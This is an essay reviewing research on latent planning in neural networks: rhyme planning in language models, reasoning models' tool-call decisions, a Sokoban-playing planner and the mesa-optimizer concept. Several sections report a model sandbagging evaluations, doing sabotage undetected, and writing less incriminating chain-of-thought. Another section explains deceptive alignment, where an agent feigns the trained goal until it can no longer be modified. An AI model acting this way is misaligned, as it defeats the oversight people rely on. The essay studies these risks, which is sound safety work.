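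Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only where it reduces their errors enough to be worthwhile. Choosing "an" because "accountant" will follow and preparing for a rhyme require separate mechanisms, so a model may acquire one without the other. Ordinary pre-training may also put little pressure on a model to prepare. If the model would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", so the mistake doesn't affect what follows. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own output, where such mistakes remain, so it might encourage more planning. Hanna and Ameisen offer this only as a hypothesis, but it matters because developers now train their leading reasoning models with reinforcement learning.

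### How widespread rhyme planning is

Maar and colleagues make the stronger claim that latent planning is a universal mechanism, and report finding it in models with as few as one billion parameters. Because they avoided transcoders, which take a lot of compute to train, they could test 23 open models from four families, with up to 32 billion parameters.

They edited the models by steering. Suppose the first line ends in "wing" and the researchers want the couplet to rhyme with "light" instead. They record the model's activity at the end of many lines that rhyme with "light", do the same for lines that rhyme with "wing", and take the averages. During a new poem they then change the activity at a single token:

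new activity = old activity + 1.5 × (average for "light" lines − average for "wing" lines)

After the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steering changed this line from the third word on, to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test whether the earlier words in the second line prepare for the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the final word and asked the model to complete what remained. Nothing in "Soaring above bathed in a golden" shows that it comes from a couplet, so if the model still tends to produce the right rhyme, those words must have led to it. All 23 models produced the right rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

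This seems to contradict what Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3, but the two groups used different standards, and a small model could easily meet one and not the other. Maar and colleagues counted any preparation above chance, and they found it weaker in smaller models. Hanna and Ameisen compared steered lines with unsteered ones and concluded that the models lack *strong* backward planning.

Some of the broader evidence from Maar and colleagues is less convincing. They also steered models between answers such as "an eye" and "a heart", and in all 23 models the article changed along with the noun. But they computed the steering from questions whose usual answers differ in both noun and article, so it may have pushed the models directly towards "a" or "an" without the models planning the noun. Hanna and Ameisen designed their experiment with fixed features to detect that kind of shortcut.

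The position of the steering also matters. All the models responded to steering on the last word of the first line, usually in the early layers. But this edit may do little more than make the later layers process "wing" as a word that rhymes with "light". The model could then refer back to the altered word whenever it needed the rhyme, without having chosen anything in advance. Steering at the line break is more informative because the line break itself contains nothing about the rhyme, so any influence it has must come from information that the model put there before starting the second line. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion.

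### Information that is present but unused

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied the line break more closely in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from activity at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. Similar probes trained on ordinary text, as a control, did no better at eight tokens ahead than a guess based on how common each word is.

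The probes recovered much more information from the couplets. In the largest model of each family, they predicted the rhyme clearly better from the line break than from the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew steadily with size, from 11 percentage points at one billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. This evidence alone would suggest that all three families learn to plan as they get larger.

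Activation patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui ran a model on two versions of a first line, such as one ending in "a sudden sense of fright" and the other in "a sudden sense of fear". They copied the activity at the line break from the second run into the first and checked whether the new line rhymed with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, the copied activity changed the rhyme in 63% of cases at the most effective layer (95% interval 48% to 78%). In every other model, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect. Patching the rhyme word worked well in most of the models, so they seem to keep using that word as they write. The activity at their line breaks contains information about the rhyme that they hardly use, much as the Sokoban network hardly uses some of the information a probe can read about the player's movements.

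In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme word has the most influence in the early layers, and the line break becomes more influential around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced this change to five attention heads, components that copy information from one token to another. Patching any one of them had no effect, and patching the top three had almost none. Patching all five made the model switch to the other rhyme in 57% of cases, about 90% of the effect of replacing all the activity at the line break. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

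The interval around the 63% is wide because the experiment used only five pairs of lines, and success ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. The contrast with the other models is too large for this uncertainty to matter much. When Ma and Rui repeated the test with steering and many more examples, they changed the rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases in Gemma-3-27B and again almost never in the other two large models. Their measure counts only the final rhyme, so it is evidence only of forward planning. The evidence that Gemma-3-27B also prepares the words leading up to the rhyme comes from Maar and colleagues.

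Size cannot fully explain the difference, because a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 uses the line break and a 70-billion-parameter Llama does not. Ma and Rui leave open what makes Gemma-3-27B different. The mechanism also does not seem to serve planning in general. In the Gemma 2 model, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering in four couplets. The heads that carry the rhyme contributed little when the model answered questions, and a different head mattered more for that task.

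### Decisions by reasoning models and agents

Rhymes are convenient to study, but the safety worry concerns actions. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, asked whether a reasoning model decides to use a tool before or after it reasons about it in writing. They tested two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using requests that listed available tools, some of them useless for the task. Just before the model wrote the first word of its reasoning, a linear probe could predict whether it would call a tool. The probe scored above 90 out of 100 for both models on two benchmarks, where guessing would score 50. Its predictions became less accurate early in the reasoning and then recovered. More than 80% of the time, its prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end.

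A probe could predict a tool call from an obvious request, such as a question about the weather when there is a weather tool, without the model having decided anything. So the researchers also steered the models towards or away from calling a tool. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether they steered towards or away from a call. Steering with an unrelated direction reversed none.

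In one example, a user asks to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model explains that it cannot play music. With steering, it reasons that the user may want the song, that it only has the volume tool, and that it should therefore set the volume to 100. The written reasoning often justified the imposed decision in this way. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned in writing. On one benchmark, steering could induce a tool call in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without.

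This shows that something readable from the model before it starts reasoning can influence its action. It does not show that the model had already decided by then, because the researchers kept steering while it wrote its reasoning and answer. To distinguish an early decision from the effect of continued steering, they would have to steer only before the first word. The experiment also tested a very short plan, a yes-or-no choice about one tool call.

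In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for longer plans in a task much like those given to small planners. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to reach a goal in a grid with walls, using a text version of the map to choose one move at a time. The researchers trained a decoder to predict ten future moves from the model's activity. The decoder had to predict all ten at once so that it could not work out later moves from its earlier guesses.

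The decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy fell quickly for longer sequences. Before the reasoning, it predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, which is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing but of little use to an overseer. For sequences of five or more moves, it did better before the reasoning than after it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the wider layout towards the immediate choice. The decoder was far less able to predict future moves than a simple probe was in the Sokoban network.

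They also decoded a rough map of the grid from the same activity. The map often placed the agent and the goal a square or two from their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded map, so some of the model's errors seem to come from an inaccurate picture of its surroundings rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

Their preliminary interventions did not establish that the model uses any of this. Patching changed the model's choices only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the move. The first is close to showing the model a different grid and the second is close to replacing its answer, so neither shows where the model keeps a plan, if it has one.

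The causal evidence for latent planning in language models mostly concerns a single word, a short phrase or one line of verse. The only action it covers is the choice to call a tool. The models studied are also well below the frontier. The clearest cases come from an older, smaller Anthropic model and a 27-billion-parameter Google model. None of these experiments found a plan for a long task in a model's internal activity and edited it to change the later steps.

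Hanna and Ameisen point out that their method is hard to apply to hidden goals, because it works backwards from a particular word, such as "an" or a rhyme. A hidden goal might influence everything an agent does without producing any single word that reveals it. They think researchers could instead work backwards from a broader action, such as a refusal or a recommendation, but few have tried. The method also needs transcoders trained for the specific model, and very few exist for large open models.

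### Plans that models write down

A frontier agent writes down much of what it plans over a long task. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why a program has become slow. The agent lists possible causes in its reasoning, runs a test, reads the result, rules out two of the causes and saves a note about what to try next. An hour later, its next step may depend on that note and the test results, which it reads as text. If the task produces more text than the model can process at once, only what the agent has saved can guide the later steps.

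When an agent plans in writing, the text is part of how it carries out the task, and overseers can read it. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought, the written reasoning before an answer, in which they try different strategies and correct mistakes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitors the full record of what these models do internally when they use tools, including the chain of thought.

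The weakness of this approach is that a model can write reasoning that differs from the computation behind its answer. Maar and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers nudged models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote explanations that justified those answers. Later work found similar behaviour in newer reasoning models. The Anthropic team that studied rhyming found a more harmless example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds 36 and 59 by estimating the sum along one path and working out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school.

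All these tasks are short enough for a model to do without writing anything down, so its explanation can be wrong without affecting the result. In a long task, where later steps rely on earlier text, it should be harder for a model to follow one plan while writing another. How much harder depends on how much the model can do without text and how well it can control what it writes.

In March 2026, the evidence on whether models can control their written reasoning was reassuring. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks with simple instructions about that reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. The models failed badly, which suggests they are unlikely to be able to keep a plan out of their written reasoning.

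Six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely deployed model at the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its chain of thought is less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. According to Forkast, a news site, the system card gives Astra a control score of 60.9%, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

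OpenAI tested Astra by trying to make it evade its monitors. The model could deliberately do badly in an evaluation, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. It infers that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This would be expected if a model can conceal only the plans it does not have to write out.

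These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show that it can do so but not how often it would without being told to. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But some of OpenAI's other measures depend on the chain of thought, including one that tracks how often a model reasons about how it will be graded or watched. A few days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that this measure counts only what the model writes down. A low count is harder to interpret if Astra writes down less of its incriminating reasoning.

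Astra's looped transformer design has also caused concern. The model can pass its activity through the same layers several times before it produces a token, much as the Sokoban network repeats its three layers before a move. More looping lets a model do more of its work without text, and Forkast links this design to Astra's less legible reasoning. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) made more cautious claims about Astra itself. They worried mainly that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for keeping the chain of thought monitorable.

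Several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, helped write a 2025 paper warning that monitoring the chain of thought, though valuable, is "fragile", according to Gizmodo. OpenAI still describes preserving the ability to monitor it as a core goal of its research. After testing Astra, the company added that developers also need ways to audit a model's alignment that go beyond reading what the model writes.

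## The argument for studying small planners

An audit could examine a model's internal activity, as well as what it writes, to work out what the model is trying to achieve. FAR.AI, the research organisation that trained the Sokoban network, wants to make this possible. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they want to be able to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. Nobody can yet do this for a frontier model, so they are starting with a network small enough to reverse-engineer.

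People defend such work for different reasons, but most of the reasons fit into one argument with five premises:

1. Some small networks really plan.
2. Researchers can understand these networks far more fully than large models.
3. Part of what they learn is not peculiar to the network they studied.
4. That part bears on safety.
5. They could not have learned it as cheaply from a larger model.

Every kind of lesson depends on the last two premises, because a lesson is a reason to choose a small planner only if it bears on safety and would be harder to learn from a larger model. The first three premises matter more for some kinds of lesson than for others.

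| Kind of lesson | What it needs most | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Premises 1 to 3; the large system must perform much the same computation | Nothing |
| Regularity | Premise 3; the large system must share whatever causes the pattern | Part of premise 2, since researchers can recognise a pattern in a network they only partly understand |
| Method | Premise 2, which supplies known answers to test the method against | Part of premise 1, since a network that does not plan is a useful control |
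| Existence proof | Premise 1 | Premise 3, since one case shows that something can happen |

### Some small networks really plan

A sceptic could accept the whole account of how the Sokoban network builds routes and still deny that it plans, because each square just adds up signals from its neighbours and a route is whatever remains active. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a simpler network from the same research programme that raises the same doubt. The network learned on 9 by 9 mazes and was then run on a 33 by 33 one. It seems to mark dead ends as negative and the start and goal as positive, and to spread these marks along the corridors. At a junction, it passes on a positive mark only after all but one of the corridors have filled, and only if any of them carried one. The squares that end up positive form the path. The FAR.AI researcher who studied this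 network calls it "technically a learned optimizer" but of little use for studying more capable ones.

Yet any planning method looks mechanical once we know its steps. A* keeps a list of positions and repeatedly extends the most promising one, and we still call this planning. A network plans if it represents its future actions and uses that representation to choose what to do. The maze network only colours in a picture of the path, so it takes no actions. The Sokoban network does act, and when researchers edit a route in its activity, the box later goes a different way.

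Those edits changed the activity on one square and redirected a box that reaches the square many moves later. When FAR.AI announced the network in *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), a reader asked whether extra thinking time might only let the network extract more complicated features from the current board, as a deeper network would. That was a reasonable alternative at the time, but it does not explain why the edits redirect the box.

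The first premise therefore holds, but most of the causal evidence for it comes from one family of networks playing one game. Taufeeque and colleagues also report a causal plan representation in a ResNet, but support that claim with probes, not interventions. Overall, the evidence for "planning" in the broad sense is stronger than the evidence for search.

### Researchers can understand them far more fully

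The Sokoban network has about 1% as many parameters as GPT-2 small, which is itself tiny by the standards of current language models. Taufeeque and colleagues believe their description of it is the most detailed of any network this complex. They concede that language models are more complex, but point out that the algorithms researchers have so far explained in language models are simpler than the Sokoban network's.

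Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the goal of understanding networks completely, while others, including Nanda's team, have turned to more pragmatic work. He compares two ways of finding a fault in a program. Printing a few values at a time gives the programmer only a few clues at once, and these may mislead, whereas a debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions together. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would help in the same way with questions that behaviour cannot settle, such as whether a model is scheming.

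His second reason is that future systems will probably look very different from today's. If developers know why a safety technique works, it is more likely to keep working on a new system, or at least to fail with some warning.

Gao also argues that researchers can measure their progress. In 2022, explaining one simple behaviour of a language model took a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team now trains language models from scratch to be easier to interpret, and can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But he admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised.

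One commenter on Gao's essay doubts that the goal is attainable. AI systems learn more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, a researcher would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network changes the answer. Large networks do contain such structure, including components that compensate when researchers disable others.

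This objection has less force against a small planner. Sokoban contains only walls, boxes, targets and one player, and the researchers could look at all 96 channels in the network. They failed to label 21 of them, so the network is not fully understood, but it seems to be far better understood than large models are. However, it is easier to understand partly because its world contains so little, which may also limit what it can teach about systems that deal with a much richer world.

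### Known answers

A small planner also lets researchers check whether an interpretability method gives the right result. In Sokoban, they can compare the result with three kinds of answer.

The simplest way to check an interpretation is to read a route from the network's activity, let the agent play, and see whether the box follows that route. Researchers can also compute a correct solution with an ordinary search program, at least on small Sokoban boards, though no known method stays fast as the boards grow. Finally, once researchers have traced the mechanism through the weights, they can check other methods against it. Checking the earlier probes against the path channels showed that the probes relied partly on channels that only correlated with the plan.

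Suppose a probe reads a route from the network that would leave a box stuck in a corner. A solver can confirm that the route is bad, but not whether the probe misread the network or the network had a bad plan. If the agent then pushes the box into the corner, the probe was probably right, yet scoring it only against the correct solution would have counted its reading as an error. The same scoring could also reward a probe powerful enough to compute the correct solution itself, even if the network had no plan.

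When researchers have both answers, they can separate the agent's errors from the method's. This is much harder with a language-model agent diagnosing why a program is slow, because there may be many good plans and no agreed way to tell whether two descriptions refer to the same plan.

Neuroscientists have a similar reason for using very small networks. The Transmitter's *Not playing around* argues that large artificial networks are a poor place to develop new methods, because it is hard to tell whether a method has revealed anything when we don't know how the network works. One group used a network with a single hidden neuron to show that silencing one element at a time gives an inaccurate picture of how a network works. They proposed silencing combinations of elements instead and later applied that method to a model with 56 billion parameters.

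The Transmitter adds that when a method fails on a toy model, it is hard to see why the problem would vanish at scale. This is a good rule for probes and interventions, which work in much the same way on any network. It doesn't cover tools that translate a language model's activity into words, because they probably can't be tested on a network that hasn't learned language.

A method's success on a small planner is also weaker evidence than its failure. The Sokoban network stores information about each square in its activity for that square, so researchers know where to look, and a method might do well only because of this convenient layout. Tests with known answers are still useful, because they can rule out bad methods with little effort.

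### Part of what they learn is not peculiar to one network

Taufeeque and colleagues themselves raise the main difficulty with the third premise. They reverse-engineered only one network design, and a transformer or another kind of network might learn a different algorithm, as might the same design trained on another game. The same structures appeared in four more Sokoban networks, so the result was not an accident of one training run, but all five networks shared the features most likely to have shaped it.

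Defenders of small models often point to biology. Gregor Mendel worked out rules of inheritance by crossing pea plants and counting their traits, and the rules turned out to apply far beyond peas. But biologists have reason to expect findings to carry over between species, because peas, mice and people inherited much of their cellular machinery from common ancestors. A Sokoban network and a language model have no common ancestor, so if they work alike, it must be because similar training or similar tasks pushed them towards the same solution.

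Even shared ancestry does not make a model organism reliable in every respect. According to The Transmitter's *Models*, mice of a popular strain for studying Alzheimer's disease develop twice as many plaques if they inherit two disease-related genes from their fathers rather than their mothers. An experimenter who did not know this could mistake an effect of breeding for an effect of a drug.

Networks might still be alike for reasons other than shared ancestry. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue that biology strongly shapes the algorithms a brain learns, but that surprisingly few biological details matter. Those that do include limits on energy and space, and neurons' inability to fire at negative rates. Models that combine such constraints with the demands of a task predict the responses of single neurons in real brains.

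If artificial networks are similar, a lesson should carry over wherever the few important constraints are the same. But nobody knows which constraints those are for planning. Apart from its one shortcut, the DRC can pass information only between neighbouring squares, which could easily be why it extends routes one square at a time. A transformer has no such restriction. The need to discard a failed route comes from the task, so other planners are more likely to share it.

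There is a more abstract reason to expect planning in many networks. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, compare two ways in which training can prepare a network for N different situations. It can tune the network's response to each situation in advance, or it can give the network an ability to search for a response when the situation arises. Let P be the total optimization that training can supply, x the amount that the network performs for itself in each situation, and f(x) what it costs training to build that ability. The remainder, P − f(x), has to be spread over all N situations, so training favours the x that maximises

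(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each unit of search ability takes 100 units of training. If there are only 10 situations, using those 100 units for tuning adds 10 units to each, which is better than the 1 unit gained from search. If there are 1,000 situations, tuning adds only 0.1 units to each, so search is better.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. They also expected networks that can store intermediate results, such as recurrent ones, to be more likely to learn optimization. The Sokoban network fits both expectations, since it has a memory and learned from 900,000 different levels. Frontier agents face far more varied situations and can keep notes. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect them to learn planning of some sort, but it gives no evidence about whether they would do it with anything like path channels.

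Gao hopes that researchers who study small models rigorously will find recurring motifs and use them to make sense of larger ones. But he has in mind a series of language models, in which researchers would learn from a fully interpretable GPT-1 how to build an interpretable GPT-2. A Sokoban network isn't part of that series, so his argument supports studying small models in general more than studying small planners.

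So the third premise is plausible for methods and broad regularities, but weak for particular mechanisms. We need evidence, rather than the analogy with biology, to determine how often findings from small models have held in larger ones.

### What they learn bears on safety

FAR.AI's researchers connect their work to safety mainly through the idea of a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that arises through training. Its objective, the *mesa-objective*, can differ from the *base objective* that training rewarded, because the two only have to agree in the situations that came up in training.

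In their example, an agent learns in mazes where every door is red, and it earns a reward for reaching a door. It could learn to seek doors or to seek red things. Either objective earns the agent the full reward until it enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

The definition depends on what happens inside a system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer was optimizing for anything. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned alternatives such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's, which lets us credit a system with goals if doing so helps predict its behavior. Under the mechanistic definition, a network is not a mesa-optimizer just because it solves more levels after a pause.

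FAR.AI's *Pacing Outside the Box* presented the Sokoban network as the first clear-cut example of a mesa-optimizer available for study, before the researchers had traced any mechanism in it. A commenter pointed out that the definition requires search. Replying to a different reader, a team member called the network a "really good mesa-optimizer candidate". Taufeeque and colleagues then reported, with low confidence, that the network does not search, which would have ruled it out as a mesa-optimizer.

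In later work on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues revived the claim in a stronger form, and now say they have settled that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The word "agentic" distinguishes their case from earlier evidence that transformers fit a linear regression to examples in their input. Fitting a regression is a kind of internal optimization, but it doesn't involve an agent acting in an environment.

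### Whether the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer

The evidence is better for the first part of the definition than for the second. The network extends partial routes, drops those that run into walls, and can hold two complete routes before one suppresses the other. Calling this a limited search through possible plans is reasonable, despite the earlier negative result.

The second part requires an explicitly represented objective by which the network ranks those plans. Taufeeque and colleagues propose that the strength of a route's activity serves as this objective. Targets raise the activity, obstacles lower it, and the network chooses the route where it is stronger. But training subtracted 0.1 from the network's reward for every step, and the path channels do not represent a route's length. The researchers could therefore get the network to choose a route of 13 squares over one of seven.

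They interpret this as a small, harmless mismatch between what training rewarded and the objective the network learned, a possibility described by the theory of mesa-optimizers. The mismatch is certainly small, since six extra pushes reduce the reward by only 0.6, while finishing the level earns 10.

The same result could also mean that the network has no explicit objective. A route's strength may be a by-product of how routes grow, and that process may favor short routes without measuring them against any standard. There would then be no mesa-objective to compare with the training reward. The two-route experiment fits both readings. In their slides, the researchers describe the network as having "sort of a value function", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

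The network's second output, which was trained to predict future reward, complicates both readings. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that it works by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network measures the length of its plan but does not use it when choosing between routes. If an edit made the network pursue a different outcome, such as keeping boxes off targets, but left its route-building intact, that would be good evidence that the network represents an objective separately from its means of achieving it.

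The answer also depends on the definition. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) applies the term to a model that itself optimizes, for example by planning, instead of memorising a good output for each situation. The Sokoban network easily meets this definition. Under the stricter 2019 definition, it is a strong candidate, but its objective remains in doubt, so the claim to have settled the question is too strong.

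### What an existence proof would establish

If the network does qualify as a mesa-optimizer, then ordinary reinforcement learning can produce one with about a million parameters, and its objective can differ from the training reward without anyone intending it. Mesa-optimization would no longer be purely hypothetical. Hubinger and colleagues expected it mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and thought that producing it at the time would probably require a setup designed for the purpose. Guez and colleagues published their network that year, and they had trained it simply to play well.

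Toy models have served this purpose before. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts used models with one to three hidden neurons to show how neural circuits could implement logical functions, as The Transmitter recounts. Such a demonstration does not depend on how closely the model resembles a brain. Beer, Barwich and Severino (2024), in *Milking a spherical cow*, stress that models play many different roles in science, although neuroscientists have tended to favour models grounded in data that make specific predictions.

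An existence proof would not show how common mesa-optimizers are, whether their objectives tend to be harmful, or whether any frontier model is one. It would be even less informative about deceptive alignment, the possibility that most worries Hubinger and colleagues. In their example, training rewards an agent for going to corner A of a grid, but the agent's objective is to reach corner B. The agent plays five rounds, and training can change it only after the first and second. It reaches B only once if it goes there immediately, because training then corrects it, but three times if it goes to A in the first two rounds.

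"Risks from Learned Optimization" lists three conditions for deceptive behaviour. The agent's objective must extend beyond the next update to its parameters, it must have some model of the objective that training is selecting for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. A network that sees only a Sokoban board has no apparent way to learn that it is in training. It could at most illustrate mechanisms that a deceptive agent might rely on.

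Some critics think the category of mesa-optimizers is a distraction. Humans presumably do not store an explicit objective function in some part of the brain, so even they might not count as optimizers under the strict definition. A network can also pursue the wrong goal without any search. For example, a small network may learn to head for the nearest key in a game that rewards it for opening chests. If the worry is that a capable system pursues the wrong goal, then showing that it is a mesa-optimizer is neither necessary nor sufficient for concern. Hubinger and colleagues themselves were unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

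The fourth premise does not depend on the label, however. *Pacing Outside the Box* describes FAR.AI's longer-term plan to detect mesa-optimizers automatically, understand their goals, and modify either the goals or the planning. A Sokoban network is a useful test for this because its goal is already known, and a method that cannot find a known goal is unlikely to find a hidden one. Researchers could make the test harder by training small planners in worlds like the one with red doors, then checking whether a method can identify the objective each network has learned before anyone changes the colour of the doors. Such experiments would bear directly on safety. The existing work on Sokoban has explained more about how a network plans than about what goal it pursues.

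### A larger model would not teach it as cheaply

Small planners are cheap enough to train repeatedly. To test why their agent paces, Taufeeque and colleagues trained twelve networks, three at each of four penalties for waiting, and ran each for 800 million steps. Researchers outside the leading companies cannot retrain a frontier model a dozen times with slightly different rewards, and the companies would rarely think it worth the cost.

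The comparison with biology offers only limited support for studying small planners. Biologists study mice partly because they are not allowed to do the same experiments on people, and neuroscientists use artificial networks partly because they cannot record and alter every connection in a living brain. Neither obstacle applies to a language model, since anyone with access to its weights can read and edit all of its activity. Studying a small planner instead is therefore worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources or is easier to understand.

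The main resource needed to study a small planner may also be researchers' time, not computing. A team has to examine channels, design levels and rule out other explanations, and it could spend those months studying an open language model instead. The answers might be less complete, but they would be about a more relevant system.

Small language models are also an alternative to small planners. The ones that Gao and his colleagues train are unusually easy to interpret and belong to the same broad family as frontier models. One commenter on his essay wants to start with single-layer language models and move up only after understanding them fully. Small language models are a more natural choice than a puzzle-playing agent for studying how language models store and combine information.

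Large language models are less suitable for studying long plans. Among the Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen tested, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, consistently planned even one word ahead. The Sokoban network represents moves 50 steps in advance with a ten-thousandth as many parameters. The Transmitter discusses whether it is useful to study complex models solving toy tasks, such as Centaur, a model with more than 70 billion parameters that imitates people in simple psychology experiments. Stafford's *The 1,000 neuron challenge* describes a competition for much smaller models, in which entrants have 1,000 neurons and less than 100 seconds of training to solve tasks in a maze. The smaller model is clearly the better choice for understanding how a network could solve a maze, but a large model's behaviour in a maze may still be worth studying if the aim is to understand that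 particular model.

The fifth premise thus holds for questions that need a long plan, a known answer and many retrained copies. One such question is what happens when developers train a network against an interpretability tool. A commenter who supports Gao's position worries that this rewards the network for hiding what the tool detects. With a small planner, researchers could retrain the network with a penalty on whatever a probe detects, then inspect the weights to see whether the plan had disappeared or had only moved to where the probe could not detect it.

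If AI systems take over the slow work of examining channels, researchers will save less time by choosing a small network. But they will also have to judge explanations that no person has worked out by hand, and to do that they will need networks whose workings they already know. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest their network as a test case for automated interpretability.

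## Whether findings from small models have held in larger ones

If different networks learn similar features and circuits, studying one helps explain the others. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, calls this universality and thinks it is likely to hold to at least some extent. According to an earlier paper he quotes, if universality mostly failed, researchers would have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these "stop changing every year".

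*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the universality hypothesis. In the strong version, all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. In the weak version, the networks share underlying principles, but each implements them in its own somewhat arbitrary way. Both versions concern networks that learn similar tasks, so expecting a finding from a Sokoban agent to hold in a language model requires a stronger assumption than either version makes.

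The best evidence on whether findings carry over to larger models comes from mechanisms simpler than planning. Researchers first described these mechanisms in small models and then looked for them in larger ones.

### Induction heads

An *induction head* is an attention head that continues a pattern the text has already shown. Suppose a story has introduced an "Inspector Varga", and the model has just written "Inspector" again. Treating each word as one token, two heads in different layers combine to supply the name:

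1. At the first mention, a head in an earlier layer adds to the token "Varga" the information that "Inspector" came before it.
2. At the second "Inspector", the induction head picks out the token that carries this information and makes the model more likely to write "Varga" next.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so the model has not just memorised common phrases. Researchers at Anthropic discovered it in transformers with two attention layers and no other layers, and one-layer models do not have it.

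Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) suggested in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads, including some that match patterns only loosely, might account for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning here means that a model predicts a text better the more of it the model has read. They followed 34 transformers through training. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed early, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational, and the researchers called their case circumstantial.

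In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested the proposal in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which compute a compact summary of a task from examples. Given "hot, cold; tall, short", function-vector heads might produce a summary like "give the opposite". When researchers insert this summary into a prompt without examples, the model performs the task.

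Yin and Steinhardt gave each model ten examples of a task followed by a new question, and measured how its accuracy changed when they disabled induction heads or function-vector heads. Disabling induction heads initially seemed to do real harm, but it had also removed some function-vector heads, because heads that scored high as one kind tended to score fairly high as the other. When the researchers spared the strongest function-vector heads, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters did about as little damage as disabling random ones. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads still did serious damage, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, both kinds mattered about equally.

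Generalising from the smallest model would therefore have led to wrong conclusions about the larger ones. But Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the disagreement between the two studies to measurement rather than model size. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, not how well it learns a task from examples. By that measure, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap narrows as models grow.

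Later work has mostly supported this division. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports it in three more models. One was built by adding layers during training, and another runs some of its layers repeatedly. Both relied more on induction heads than the third, a standard model, so the balance depends on architecture as well as size.

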